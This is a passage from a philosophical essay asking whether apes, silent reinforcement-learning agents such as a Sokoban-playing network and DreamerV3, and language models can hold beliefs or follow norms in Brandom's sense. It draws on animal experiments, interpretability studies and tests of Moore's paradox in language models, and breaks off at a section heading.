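Brandom rules out belief without language by requiring a particular kind of social practice. In a July 2018 interview, published in Frápolli and Wischin's *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI* (2019), he calls the boundary between sapience and the rest "a sharp, bright line". He credits the psychologist Michael Tomasello with showing that some apes adopt normative attitudes towards one another. But he says that discursive creatures must also distinguish commitments from entitlements, work out how one commitment affects others, and be able to acquire entitlements from what others tell them. Brandom sees no evidence that apes do this, and reports that Tomasello agreed.

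The choice between boxes in the stone experiment cannot show whether the chimpanzee distinguishes commitment to a claim from entitlement to it. The chimpanzee apparently lost its entitlement to think that there was food in the box, but a single degree of confidence that rose with the rattle and fell with the stone would produce the same choices. To distinguish the two, a creature must be able to treat someone as committed to a claim that she is no longer entitled to, as Tom would have treated Mara if she had stood by her claim about the bear but could not defend it.

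The evidence about learning from others is mixed. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reviews an experiment by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues in which apes chose the box with the bigger reward and then saw both rewards through lenses that changed their apparent size. When the second view conflicted with the first, the apes looked into the boxes from above before choosing again. But when a partner pointed to the other box, children checked again and chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, however, reports that chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only a competitor had evidence than when only they did. This effect was weaker than in the stone test. It also doesn't show that chimpanzees hold others responsible for claims, since an animal can learn from a competitor's choice as it can from a footprint.

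### A fact about animals or a use of the word "belief"?

Brandom's remarks about apes include a factual claim that experiments could refute by showing that apes track commitments and entitlements separately. But if we have already defined belief as something only creatures who give and ask for reasons can have, no experiment can settle whether an animal that doesn't track them separately could still have beliefs.

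In *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (2001), Colin Allen warns against adopting a strict definition of intentionality too early. He points out that people studied gold long before they knew about atomic structure. They picked out samples by properties such as colour and hardness, compared them, and revised their classification as they learned more. If they had started with a strict definition, they would have prejudged what gold was. Allen thinks we should likewise treat theories of intentionality as starting points for comparing people, animals and computers.

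Brandom could reply that his line marks a real difference, not just a preference about words. People do hold each other to claims in ways that apes apparently do not. Hanna Schleihauf, who led the chimpanzee study, also thinks that giving and asking for reasons may be what makes human thinking special. But this could be true even if other animals have beliefs they never discuss.

Brandom also draws a *sharp* line partly because of his method. He says in the interview that his pragmatism generally favours intermediate cases while his rationalism favours clear divisions, and that here he sides with rationalism. The abilities in these experiments do not divide neatly between speakers and non-speakers. Chimpanzees respond well to the stone, while children who already talk fail part of the four-cup task. *Nonverbal Rationality?* found that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs all failed to respond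 selectively to unreliable informants, though to different degrees. These results give us little reason to expect a sharp boundary in belief, though they do not rule one out in social practices.

If "belief" just means a commitment that one can be asked to defend, then chimpanzees have no beliefs, and neither does any machine that never communicates. But that would tell us little about whether their states have content. To show that such machines lack the kind of content beliefs have, Brandom needs the stronger claim that only participants in discursive practice can have it. The animal experiments make this claim less plausible. A good explanation of the stone test is that the chimpanzee took the noise as evidence of food in the box and then learned that it was not. Brandom can insist that this explanation is only our way of describing the animal, but he would need an argument for treating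 the chimpanzee differently from a four-year-old who did the same.

### Language and company

These experiments provide much less evidence about whether a thinker needs to live with others. The chimpanzees on Ngamba Island and the zoo apes all lived in groups. A young ape that grabs food from a stronger one may get bitten, which is at least a little like the beating Brandom's villagers give a man who enters the hut without a leaf. Someone who gave up the language requirement could therefore still argue that having beliefs depends on simple social norms.

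Orangutans are a slightly better test because adults in the wild spend much of their time alone, but young orangutans stay with their mothers for years and can learn from them. All of these animals have had some social life, unlike Kirk's engineers, so the case for a completely solitary believer still rests mainly on argument.

Evidence from animals therefore gives more support to the claim that a silent robot working among people has beliefs than to the same claim about the lone rover. We could, however, give the rover a version of the stone test. Suppose it has recorded ice behind the ridge because of the vapour, and then detects a leak in its own heater that could have left the same trace. If it withdrew the entry before looking behind the ridge, but kept entries for which it had other evidence, it would be responding to a loss of evidence much as the chimpanzees did, and it would have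 learned to do so alone.

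## Would game-playing agents and robots that never speak count as believers?

The rover is imaginary, but engineers have built many machines that learn by trial and error without language. Most of them use *reinforcement learning*. At each step the machine, which researchers call an agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Its action affects what it observes next, and the learning procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over many steps. An agent that learns an Atari game, for example, observes the pixels on the screen and gets its rewards from changes in the score.

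### Stored values and predicted consequences

As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains, such agents can learn in two main ways. A *model-free* agent need only learn how much reward tends to follow each action. One common method keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the procedure moves this estimate in the direction of

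*R* + *γ*Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the new state, *a′* is the best action available there, and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot must open a gate to reach some ice, and picking up the ice earns a reward of 10. Its estimates all start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the difference. On the first run, opening the gate earns nothing, so its estimate stays at 0, while the estimate for picking up the ice rises to 5. On the second run, the difference for opening the gate is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The robot comes to open the gate because doing so has a high value, but it has no record that the gate leads to ice.

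A *model-based* agent does keep such a record. It learns which state follows each action and how much reward each state brings, then uses both to choose its actions. One algorithm, R-Max, stores this information in two tables, looks ahead a fixed number of steps, and takes the first action of the most rewarding sequence.

The two robots behave differently when their tanks are full and ice becomes worthless. Once the model-based robot has updated its value for ice, it can stop opening the gate immediately, and it can still use its record of where the gate leads if something else on the other side later becomes valuable. The model-free robot will keep opening the gate until further experience has lowered its estimate. The model-based robot's record is therefore much more like a belief.

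### Butlin on acting for reasons

In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2023), Butlin argues that model-based agents act for reasons. According to Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Butlin's argument is that these agents represent what their actions lead to and how valuable the results are, and use both to choose. If a robot's goal is to get ice, the fact that opening a gate leads to ice counts in favour of opening it. On Butlin's view, a robot that opens the gate because it represents this fact is acting for a reason.

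Butlin requires less for mere agency. An agent must learn to respond selectively to its inputs, and its learning must be sensitive to what its outputs make possible later. The image classifier AlexNet fails the second condition because, during training, it receives the correct label for each picture and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Model-free and model-based learners meet both conditions.

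More surprisingly, Butlin denies that a network would be an agent if engineers used AlexNet's training method to make it copy every move of a skilled Atari player. The network would make the same moves, but its training would never have been sensitive to their results. Butlin's denial is plausible if, as Butlin thinks, having a goal depends on the system's history. But sensitivity to results during training is a less plausible test for belief, since the copy might have developed the same internal picture of the game as the original player and used it in the same way.

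Dung objects that Butlin's conditions for acting for reasons are too weak. The brain may calculate the outcomes of possible movements when someone reaches for a cup, but if she can neither reflect on these calculations nor experience them, they do not seem to be *her* reasons. Dung thinks that a system's reasons have to be, or be represented by, something like its beliefs. For belief, he adopts three conditions from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak:

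- The system's information is separate enough from its motivation to combine with different goals and with other information.
- This information has some structure, typically with parts that represent objects or properties.
- The system can take in new information, sort it and correct itself in the light of it.

Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based agents might meet these conditions. He adds that acting for reasons may also require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. Even if it does, belief does not require that ability. A small child can believe that her ball is under the sofa even if she cannot assess her reasons for thinking so.

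### Editing the plans of a Sokoban player

The line between the two kinds of agent is less clear in practice, because a model-free agent may learn to predict consequences even though nobody designed it to. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free network that rivalled model-based agents at the game. It also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that it was planning.

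In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this type on 250 million steps of play and examined its internal workings. They would count it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

For each square of the board, they first asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if ever. The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square. The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that take weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the answers. These did far better than similar probes given only the board. This comparison was needed to check that the probes weren't just computing the answers from the board.

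Together, the answers for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level the network first marked an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before it moved, its routes predicted what it later did more accurately.

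A probe can also detect information that a network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They made 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

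| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit at the start of the longer route nearly dictates the network's next move, so a change in that move alone would prove little. But the researchers stopped making the edit once the player had passed that square, and the network still completed the route and solved the level, which is good evidence that the patterns are part of a plan.

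*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how another network of the same type builds its plans. The network stores them in 59 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square. In one channel, for example, a high number means that a box on that square will go right. The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time, in the direction a push would move the box. Walls produce negative numbers, which can spread back along a route until the network abandons it. So the network has learned part of a model of how the game works.

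The researchers also erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. This cut the proportion of levels it solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The network evidently relies on plans it has already made. Strengthening the connections that extend routes enabled it to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

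### Does the Sokoban player believe anything?

On Dretske's later theory, a state is a simple belief if learning has given it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Some of the network's channels track where the boxes and targets are, and they fit this theory well. They probably would not have come to guide successful pushes in training if they had not indicated where the boxes were.

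The channels that store routes are more like intentions than beliefs. A high number in a "right" channel goes with a later push to the right largely because it helps cause that push. A belief about where a box is should change to match the board, but these states lead the agent to change the board to match them.

The network also meets Shea's conditions for representation. It solves many levels it was not trained on, its past rewards explain why it plays as it does, and its grids of numbers correspond to the squares of the board. A channel represents whatever best explains this success. A channel that tracks boxes probably represents the presence of something the player can push, not a pattern of pixels, because only things that move when pushed can end up on targets.

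It is harder to say when the network misrepresents something. A fairly clear case would be a level that it fails because it keeps to a route that cannot work. The network cannot solve some levels, so such errors probably occur, but to be sure we would have to check that its plan caused the failure. Marking a blocked route and then dropping it need not be an error, just as a driver can consider a road and then remember that it is closed without making a mistake.

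Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network usually takes the shorter of two routes even though the numbers in its route channels don't represent length. Routes grow in these channels at a limited speed, and the network picks whichever connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one. Because each step reduces the network's reward by 0.1, an observer would naturally but wrongly say that it believes this route to be shorter. The researchers used the mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths, where someone relying on the intentional stance would have predicted the shorter one. Dennett could treat this as a rare exception to a real pattern, but a functionalist who cares about inner causes should say that the network has no belief about which route is shorter.

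The network does well on Bratman's conditions for intention. Competing routes for the same box suppress each other until one wins, so its plans tend to be consistent. It fills in the steps between a box and its target. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, it stores the second push until the first box has gone through. It does not show that it can reflect on these standards, and nothing suggests that it is conscious.

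The Sokoban player most clearly lacks a second goal. It can cope with extra boxes and targets, and with walls that appear in the middle of a game, so it can combine its information about boxes with new information about the board. But everything it does serves the aim of getting boxes onto targets. We do not know whether it could use the same states to keep a box off a target without a new reward and more training. One reason for doubt is an Atari-playing network, mentioned by Butlin, that lost its ability to play one game when engineers trained it on another. Until someone tests the Sokoban player on a second goal, the case that it has simple intentions is stronger than the case that it has beliefs.

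### Agents with a model of the world

An agent that learns an explicit model might be more flexible. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) present in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, consists of three networks. The *world model* predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get if it takes a given action. The *critic* estimates how good the predicted situations are, and the *actor* chooses what to do. The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates.

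With the same settings throughout, this procedure learned over 150 tasks, from controlling simulated robots to playing Atari games. It was the first to learn to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human examples. Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, whereas an expert human player needs 20 to 30 minutes.

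The world model has a standard of correctness that doesn't require a teacher. Given five frames of a video and the actions that follow, it can predict the next 45 frames. If it predicts an open passage and the next frame shows a wall, the prediction is wrong even if nobody labels the frame or challenges the prediction, and training changes the model accordingly.

But Dreamer does not use its model in the way Butlin's argument suggests. Its predictions explain why it has the habits it has, but when it acts, it responds to the present situation "without lookahead". It resembles a tennis player who mentally rehearses shots the night before a match and then plays by habit. So it is unclear whether Dreamer makes a move *because* it will lead to a diamond, or only because it has practised moves that do.

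The same feature limits how flexibly Dreamer can pursue a new goal. In principle, engineers could keep the part of the model that predicts what happens next, replace the part that predicts reward, and let the actor practise again in imagination. The agent could then learn to avoid diamonds without playing the game again. Its information would be partly separate from its goal, which we don't know to be true of the Sokoban player. But it would have to form new habits before it could act on the new goal.

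*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that looks ahead when it acts. It predicts what several possible sequences of movements would look like, compares these predictions with a description of the task, and carries out the sequence that fits best. In simulation, it solved 87% of 288 tasks with unfamiliar instructions and visual signals. Ten systems of another kind, which turn images and instructions into movements, averaged 22%. With a real robot arm, it succeeded in 55 of 60 attempts to pick up and place an object.

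Here the same prediction can serve different goals. The prediction that a movement will leave a cup on a shelf is a reason to make the movement if the instruction is to put the cup there, and a reason not to if the instruction is to clear the shelf. This comes close to Newen and Starzak's first condition and to Butlin's picture of acting for reasons.

The robot is a poor example of an agent without language. It never speaks, but it takes its goals from written instructions and compares them with its predictions using a model that other researchers had already trained on video and language. Earlier systems use a picture of the desired result instead of instructions. Such a picture is hard to get in advance for a new task, but that is a practical problem. Neither looking ahead nor using one prediction for several goals seems to require words.

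### Does a silent agent attribute beliefs to its opponents?

The discussion so far concerns whether a silent agent could have beliefs of its own. Under reading (a), first-class intentionality requires the agent to attribute beliefs to *others*, and games with opponents are the obvious place to look for this ability.

Skill at a game like table tennis is not enough to make an agent a believer. Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace learned by model-free reinforcement learning. TechRadar's *It totally blew my mind* reports that it won three of five matches against elite players in 2025, and Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that it beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026. But Ace measures the ball's spin in real time, according to AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026), and this may be enough for it to return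 a shot without representing what its opponent is trying to do.

Driving gives an agent a clearer reason to represent others. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes like those in the Sokoban study to look for the network's own plans and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. But a network could predict that the car ahead will turn left without attributing anything to the driver, just as it might predict the path of a rolling ball.

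A silent robot might compete with a rival for ice at two places, A and B. It could attribute a goal to the rival by using its own planner to work out what it would do if it were heading for each place. A rival heading for A might turn left at a junction 80% of the time, and one heading for B only 20%. If the robot initially treats the two destinations as equally likely, one left turn makes A four times as likely as B, and a second such turn makes it 16 times as likely. If a rock then blocks the way to A, the robot will expect the rival to drive round it, whereas a robot that only extrapolated from the rival's past movements would not.

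This method doesn't require language. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions of intention that apply to reinforcement learning systems. If researchers can use such a definition to work out what an agent intends, another agent could in principle do the same with its rivals without having a word for "intention".

Attributing a *belief* to the rival takes more. Suppose the ice at A melts while the rival is far away, and only the robot detects this. If the robot represents just the rival's goal and where the ice is, it will now expect the rival to go to B. To predict correctly that the rival will still drive to A, the robot needs to keep a separate record of where the rival thinks the ice is.

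If the robot could predict only that rivals go where they last detected ice, a sceptic could fairly say that it had merely learned a rule. But suppose it makes the same prediction whether the rival detected the ice directly, followed another vehicle's tracks to it or saw it from a hill. Suppose it also expects a rival with an empty tank to drive to A, and one that slips on ice when loaded to keep away. We could write a separate rule for each combination, but it would be simpler to suppose that the robot has one state that all these kinds of evidence can change and that affects all these predictions. Researchers could test this as Bush and colleagues tested for plans, by editing the supposed state and seeing whether all the predictions changed together. If they did, there would be a good case that the robot attributes to its rival something very like a belief that there is ice at A.

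Brandom would probably say that the robot is still only predicting. Lena took Mara to be *committed* to her claim about the bear, and would have denied that Mara was entitled to the claim if Mara could not defend it. The robot doesn't hold the rival to anything when the rival reaches A and finds bare ground. At most, it may treat the rival's drive as a failure to get ice.

That is a real difference, but attributing a belief may not require what Lena does. A hunter who hides downwind of a deer expects it to behave as though nobody were there. He takes it to be mistaken without thinking that it owes anyone a defence. If his attitude counts as attributing a belief, the robot's could too, even though neither holds the other creature to a norm. Brandom can reply that the hunter's own thoughts have content only because he belongs to a community. To exclude the robot, which has no community, this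 reply would need his argument that original content depends on social norms. On Shea's theory, however, the robot's training could have given its states content without such norms.

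## Do language models follow norms, and do they need to?

Language models are in almost the opposite position to the lone rover, which deals with ice and boulders but has nobody to talk to. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to give useful answers. If someone asks whether whales are warm-blooded, the model will answer, give a reason, and apologise if the answer turns out to be wrong. Those are moves in Brandom's game of scorekeeping. It is less clear whether any of them commits the model to anything, or whether it only produces the words that a committed speaker would use.

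### Brandom on machines

In his 2018 interview with Frápolli and Wischin, Brandom says he sees no reason in principle why computers could not make claims and give reasons. John Searle has argued that artificial intelligence without feeling makes no sense. Brandom disagrees because he separates *sentience*, the awareness that people share with other animals, from *sapience*, the ability to give and ask for reasons, and does not think that sapience requires sentience.

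A machine might join our practice by using words that people have already made meaningful. A group of machines might also found its own practice, in which their signals had meaning because of how the machines treated one another. Brandom thinks founding a practice would be much harder than joining one, but he sees no barrier in principle to either.

He even calls computers "second-class members of our discursive community", because people use them to extend their own senses and treat them as reporters. A driver whose satnav reports a closed road may pass the news on, much as Tom repeated Mara's claim about the bear. But if a passenger asks what the report is based on, the driver does not expect the satnav to justify it.

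In an earlier lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007) accepts Alan Turing's idea that conversation is the right test of intelligence. If nobody could tell a machine from a human speaker, however long the conversation lasted and wherever it led, he sees no point in denying that the machine was really talking. Many philosophers who use his theory against language models apply a stricter standard than he does.

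### Knowing what to ignore

Brandom's main doubt in 2018 concerned *non-monotonic* reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Suppose a woman knows that a shop opens at nine, and infers at ten that she can buy milk there. She should drop that conclusion if she learns that it is a public holiday, and return to it if she then learns that this shop stays open on holidays. In a deductive argument, by contrast, an extra premise can never stop the conclusion from following.

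Almost anything could turn out to matter to an inference, and nobody has time to check everything. Brandom borrows an example from Jerry Fodor, who calls every particle a *fridgeon* whenever Fodor's fridge is on. When the fridge turns on, every floor is therefore made of fridgeons. Someone about to cross a room should usually ignore this, but not always, because it would matter if a bomb under the floor were wired to the fridge. She has to know what to ignore for each inference separately.

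In the 2007 lecture, Brandom uses this to argue against the idea that a program could build the ability to talk out of simpler abilities:

1. Anyone who can talk can describe endlessly many properties like being made of fridgeons.
2. To reason at all, she has to ignore nearly all of them, and different ones for different inferences.
3. A creature without language cannot attend to such properties, so it cannot have the skill of ignoring them.
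4. There is therefore no reason to expect that a set of step-by-step instructions could produce this skill from abilities that a creature without language might have.

He does not think the argument is conclusive, and he sees that it might also imply that children cannot learn to talk, which they do. He answers that training can give a creature a new ability even when no set of instructions would get it there from the abilities it already has. People who can draw horses may learn to draw their friends, though nobody could write down the steps in between. We can find out whether a given kind of training works on a given kind of creature only by trying it.

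This answer supports the case for language models. Engineers trained them rather than giving them a list of things to ignore, and the argument against step-by-step instructions does not apply to abilities that come from training. In 2018 Brandom thought it was an open question whether neural networks would be able to handle non-monotonic reasoning. The models of 2026 have no trouble with shops on public holidays or with fridgeons. Those that work for hours on a large program have to ignore most of it and still notice the one change that breaks something. They sometimes get this wrong, but so do people, and Brandom allows that the ability may be "fallible and incomplete". The problem he called the biggest technical challenge no longer looks like a good reason to exclude language models.

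### Conforming to norms without following them

Other reasons do not depend on how well the models reason. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, uses Brandom's argument about regularities to conclude that a model's answers only conform to the patterns of good inference. When a child says something false, adults treat her as having committed herself to it and expect her to correct it, whereas engineers only adjust a model until it reproduces the regularities in its training text. On this view, the model's outputs simulate assertions, and Sambrotta calls them "degenerate speech acts".

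Sambrotta also rejects two compromise positions. One treats a chatbot as speaking for somebody, as a press officer does, but there is usually no identifiable person it speaks for. The other treats its answers as early attempts at assertion, like a toddler's. Sambrotta replies that a toddler partly grasps the norms of inference, whereas a model responds to a different kind of norm, concerning which words tend to occur together.

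That last step is weak. A system's training method does not settle what it learned, and a model that predicts arguments well may have had to learn which claims support which. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people also follow norms by completing patterns, using something like a language model in the brain. They usually behave appropriately without deliberating, by filling in what someone like them would do in the circumstances. If this theory is even roughly right, we cannot dismiss a model just because it completes patterns. Brandom would object that the theory describes only what people do, not what they ought to do, but then the objection to language models cannot rest on how they work.

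Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers an argument that does not. Suppose a model tells an accountant that a client's tax is due in March. According to Fenoglio, three things hold of this exchange:

- Only the accountant can enforce a standard of correctness, by checking the date.
- Only people answer for the result. If the date is wrong, the firm pays the fine.
- The answer counts for nothing until somebody reads it and accepts or rejects it.

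Fenoglio thinks that these conditions hold however capable the model becomes, and that greater fluency only makes them easier to forget. Undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge the speaker, penalise her and withdraw her entitlements. No behavioural test can show that a model occupies such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

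This fits Brandom's view that commitments are social statuses. But it makes being a speaker depend heavily on whether others will listen. Courts have at times refused testimony from whole classes of people, yet those people still made assertions. Fenoglio could reply that they kept score on one another. That is a good reply, but it raises the question of machines that also keep score on one another. Fenoglio mentions an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which conventions emerged among interacting language models, and says that these conventions are only stable patterns until people take them up. If a human community can create norms without outsiders, it is hard to see why a community of machines would need us. However, the models in that experiment had already learned from human text, so they did not create a practice from nothing.

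Some critics appeal to consciousness. Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, explains commitment with the example of a woman who joins a library. She commits herself to the rules by signing the form, and her card entitles her to use the books. Kublikowski considers the objection that a chess program likewise has an obligation to make legal moves and a right to take its turn, and replies that the program is not conscious. Brandom cannot use this reply, because he denies that sapience requires sentience.

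In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) also argues that a model does not own its outputs as commitments. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next word or part of a word and usually picks one at random, so the same question can receive different answers. Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. But engineers can make a model always take the most probable word, and that would not change whether it has commitments. His argument depends instead on his further claim that the aboutness of a model's outputs is only derived.

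### Sensitive to norms, or responsible to them?

By contrast, Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* argues that language models already take part in linguistic practice. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model describes the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that the question was about Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the town's own Eiffel Tower, which has a cowboy hat on top. The model has responded to a question, cleared up a misunderstanding and corrected its answer. Leighton thinks that language coordinates people through these abilities, and that theories of meaning differ only in what else they require.

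Leighton holds that language models are *norm-sensitive* but not *norm-responsible*, meaning that they adjust to norms but do not recognize themselves as bound by them. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a user corrects it, the model will apologize, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. Leighton infers that the model never really revised anything.

Poor memory limits how long a commitment lasts, but it does not show that a language model never made one. A woman with severe amnesia may admit a mistake and repeat it the next day, but she still took her claim back for the length of the conversation. Leighton has a better point about models that do have a memory, which might retrieve their earlier outputs without treating them as binding on what they do next.

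*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) looks for that sort of ownership in a single answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. When Muhammad told the model to suppose that research had contradicted one of its optimistic premises, it stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not clearly own the withdrawal. The method is good, but one answer from one model is weak evidence.

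Leighton also requires a responsible speaker to be aware of herself as the maker of her claims. Brandom's scorekeepers only have to treat themselves and others *in practice* as bound by what they say. Users already treat models this way to a small extent. A lawyer who catches a model inventing a court case may refuse its citations but still accept its advice about grammar. She may also ask for its sources or point out that it has contradicted itself. She wouldn't do either with a faulty thermometer, so she seems to be doing more than judging the model unreliable. "Second-class member" describes the model's present position rather well, because people challenge it and often get a relevant reply, but look for a person to blame when something goes wrong.

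### Is human feedback a social sanction?

Since Brandom bases norms on sanctions, we might look for norms in the way engineers train models on human approval. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and say which is better. Engineers then train a second network to give each answer a score, *r*, that matches these verdicts. In the usual version,

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

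If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Finally, engineers adjust the model so that its answers tend to score highly. The resulting model admits uncertainty, refuses some requests and apologises for mistakes because people preferred answers that did these things.

Training a model on human ratings resembles the beatings in Brandom's story about the villagers and their hut. The raters belong to a community with standards, and their employers can tell them that they have rated an answer wrongly. So norms bind the raters, but it does not follow that these norms bind the model.

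A low score seems more like conditioning than like barring an offender from a festival. It changes the model's weights so that similar answers become less likely, but it doesn't take away any entitlement. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that reward can teach a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Leibo and colleagues count frowns, gossip and imprisonment as social sanctions, and think we can explain their effects on people without assuming that each person maximizes a single reward. But human feedback reaches the model only after someone has converted it into a single reward.

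Training a model in this way does not show that it cannot follow a norm. Parents also condition children, with smiles and scoldings, before the children can understand reasons. In Brandom's own account, training can produce an ability that was not present in the training. For example, scolding shapes a child's dispositions, and she later holds other people to their promises. We should therefore judge a model by what it can do after training. If a model receives any social sanction in Brandom's sense, it is more likely to be the lawyer's refusal to accept its citations than the adjustment of its weights.

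### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

One sign that a language model follows norms would be some grasp of what an assertion commits a speaker to. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining, then denies believing it. In Brandom's terms, she undertakes a commitment and disowns it in the same sentence.

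In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues reported the first test of this paradox in language models. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and continued each in three ways: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". They told 12 models that a woman called Robin had sincerely made one of these remarks, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted remarks ending "but that's okay" most often, those ending "but it isn't" least often, and Moore's kind, ending "but I don't believe that", in between, as people do. Only Claude Haiku 5.5, when it reasoned before answering, departed from this order.

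When the researchers reworded the sentence, most models still marked it as odd. The models accepted the original wording much more often when Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a school worksheet and adding her own comment. This suggests that they had not simply memorized a bad string of words. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models marked a remark as making sense.

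| What Robin says in the classroom | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +40 | +53 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +15 | +6 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | +10 | −4 |

"It's my turn" was not on the worksheet, so Robin was asserting it rather than reading it out, and the classroom setting did little to excuse her. The models evidently distinguished the two, but they may have learned to do so from philosophy books, since the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

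Zheng and colleagues therefore asked whether the models were reasoning about the speaker. They had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various things in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she had said them. In one situation, Robin has seen evidence that a glass walkway is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Most of the models expected her to say that the walkway was not safe, and never "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when asked to interpret that sentence, the same models thought she might well be in this situation. With reasoning switched on, each family of models showed this sort of mismatch in 27% to 58% of the situations where, by their own ratings, Robin would not have used the sentence.

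Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. This supports Sambrotta slightly more than Leighton. The study did not include the largest proprietary models, and what a model writes while reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. The researchers also did not ask people the questions about Robin's 12 situations, and people might answer inconsistently too. Most importantly, the models were judging Robin's assertions rather than their own. Someone can follow a norm without being good at answering questions about it, so it would be more revealing to test whether models stand by their own assertions.

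### Meaningful words without a speaker

Perhaps a language model's words can mean something even if no norm binds the model. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes about these models to older disagreements about language and cognition. Several older theories of meaning do not require speakers to follow norms.

Jumbly Grindrod, in "Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality" (2024), suggests starting with theories of how words get their content rather than how minds get theirs. One is Ruth Millikan's theory that a word, like a frog's signal, has a function that comes from its history. People keep using "ice" as they do because it has helped speakers and hearers deal with ice, and each use copies earlier ones. A model that learns the word from millions of sentences is also copying it, so its "ice" belongs to the same family as ours and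 can have the same function whether or not the model has a mind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. For example, "bank" can mean a place for money or the side of a river, and it is natural to think that the speaker's intention determines which. They accept that the models' outputs seem meaningful and that people can learn truths from them.

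Leighton gives an example on the other side, in which someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a piece of paper, without meaning to tell anyone anything, and a passer-by reads it and plans accordingly. It would be strange to say that the note meant nothing. Intentions clearly matter to what a *speaker* means, and they may be needed to settle some ambiguities. But if a model's sentence about a bank goes on to mention fishing rods, that context seems enough to settle which sense of "bank" is meant.

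### Borrowed reference

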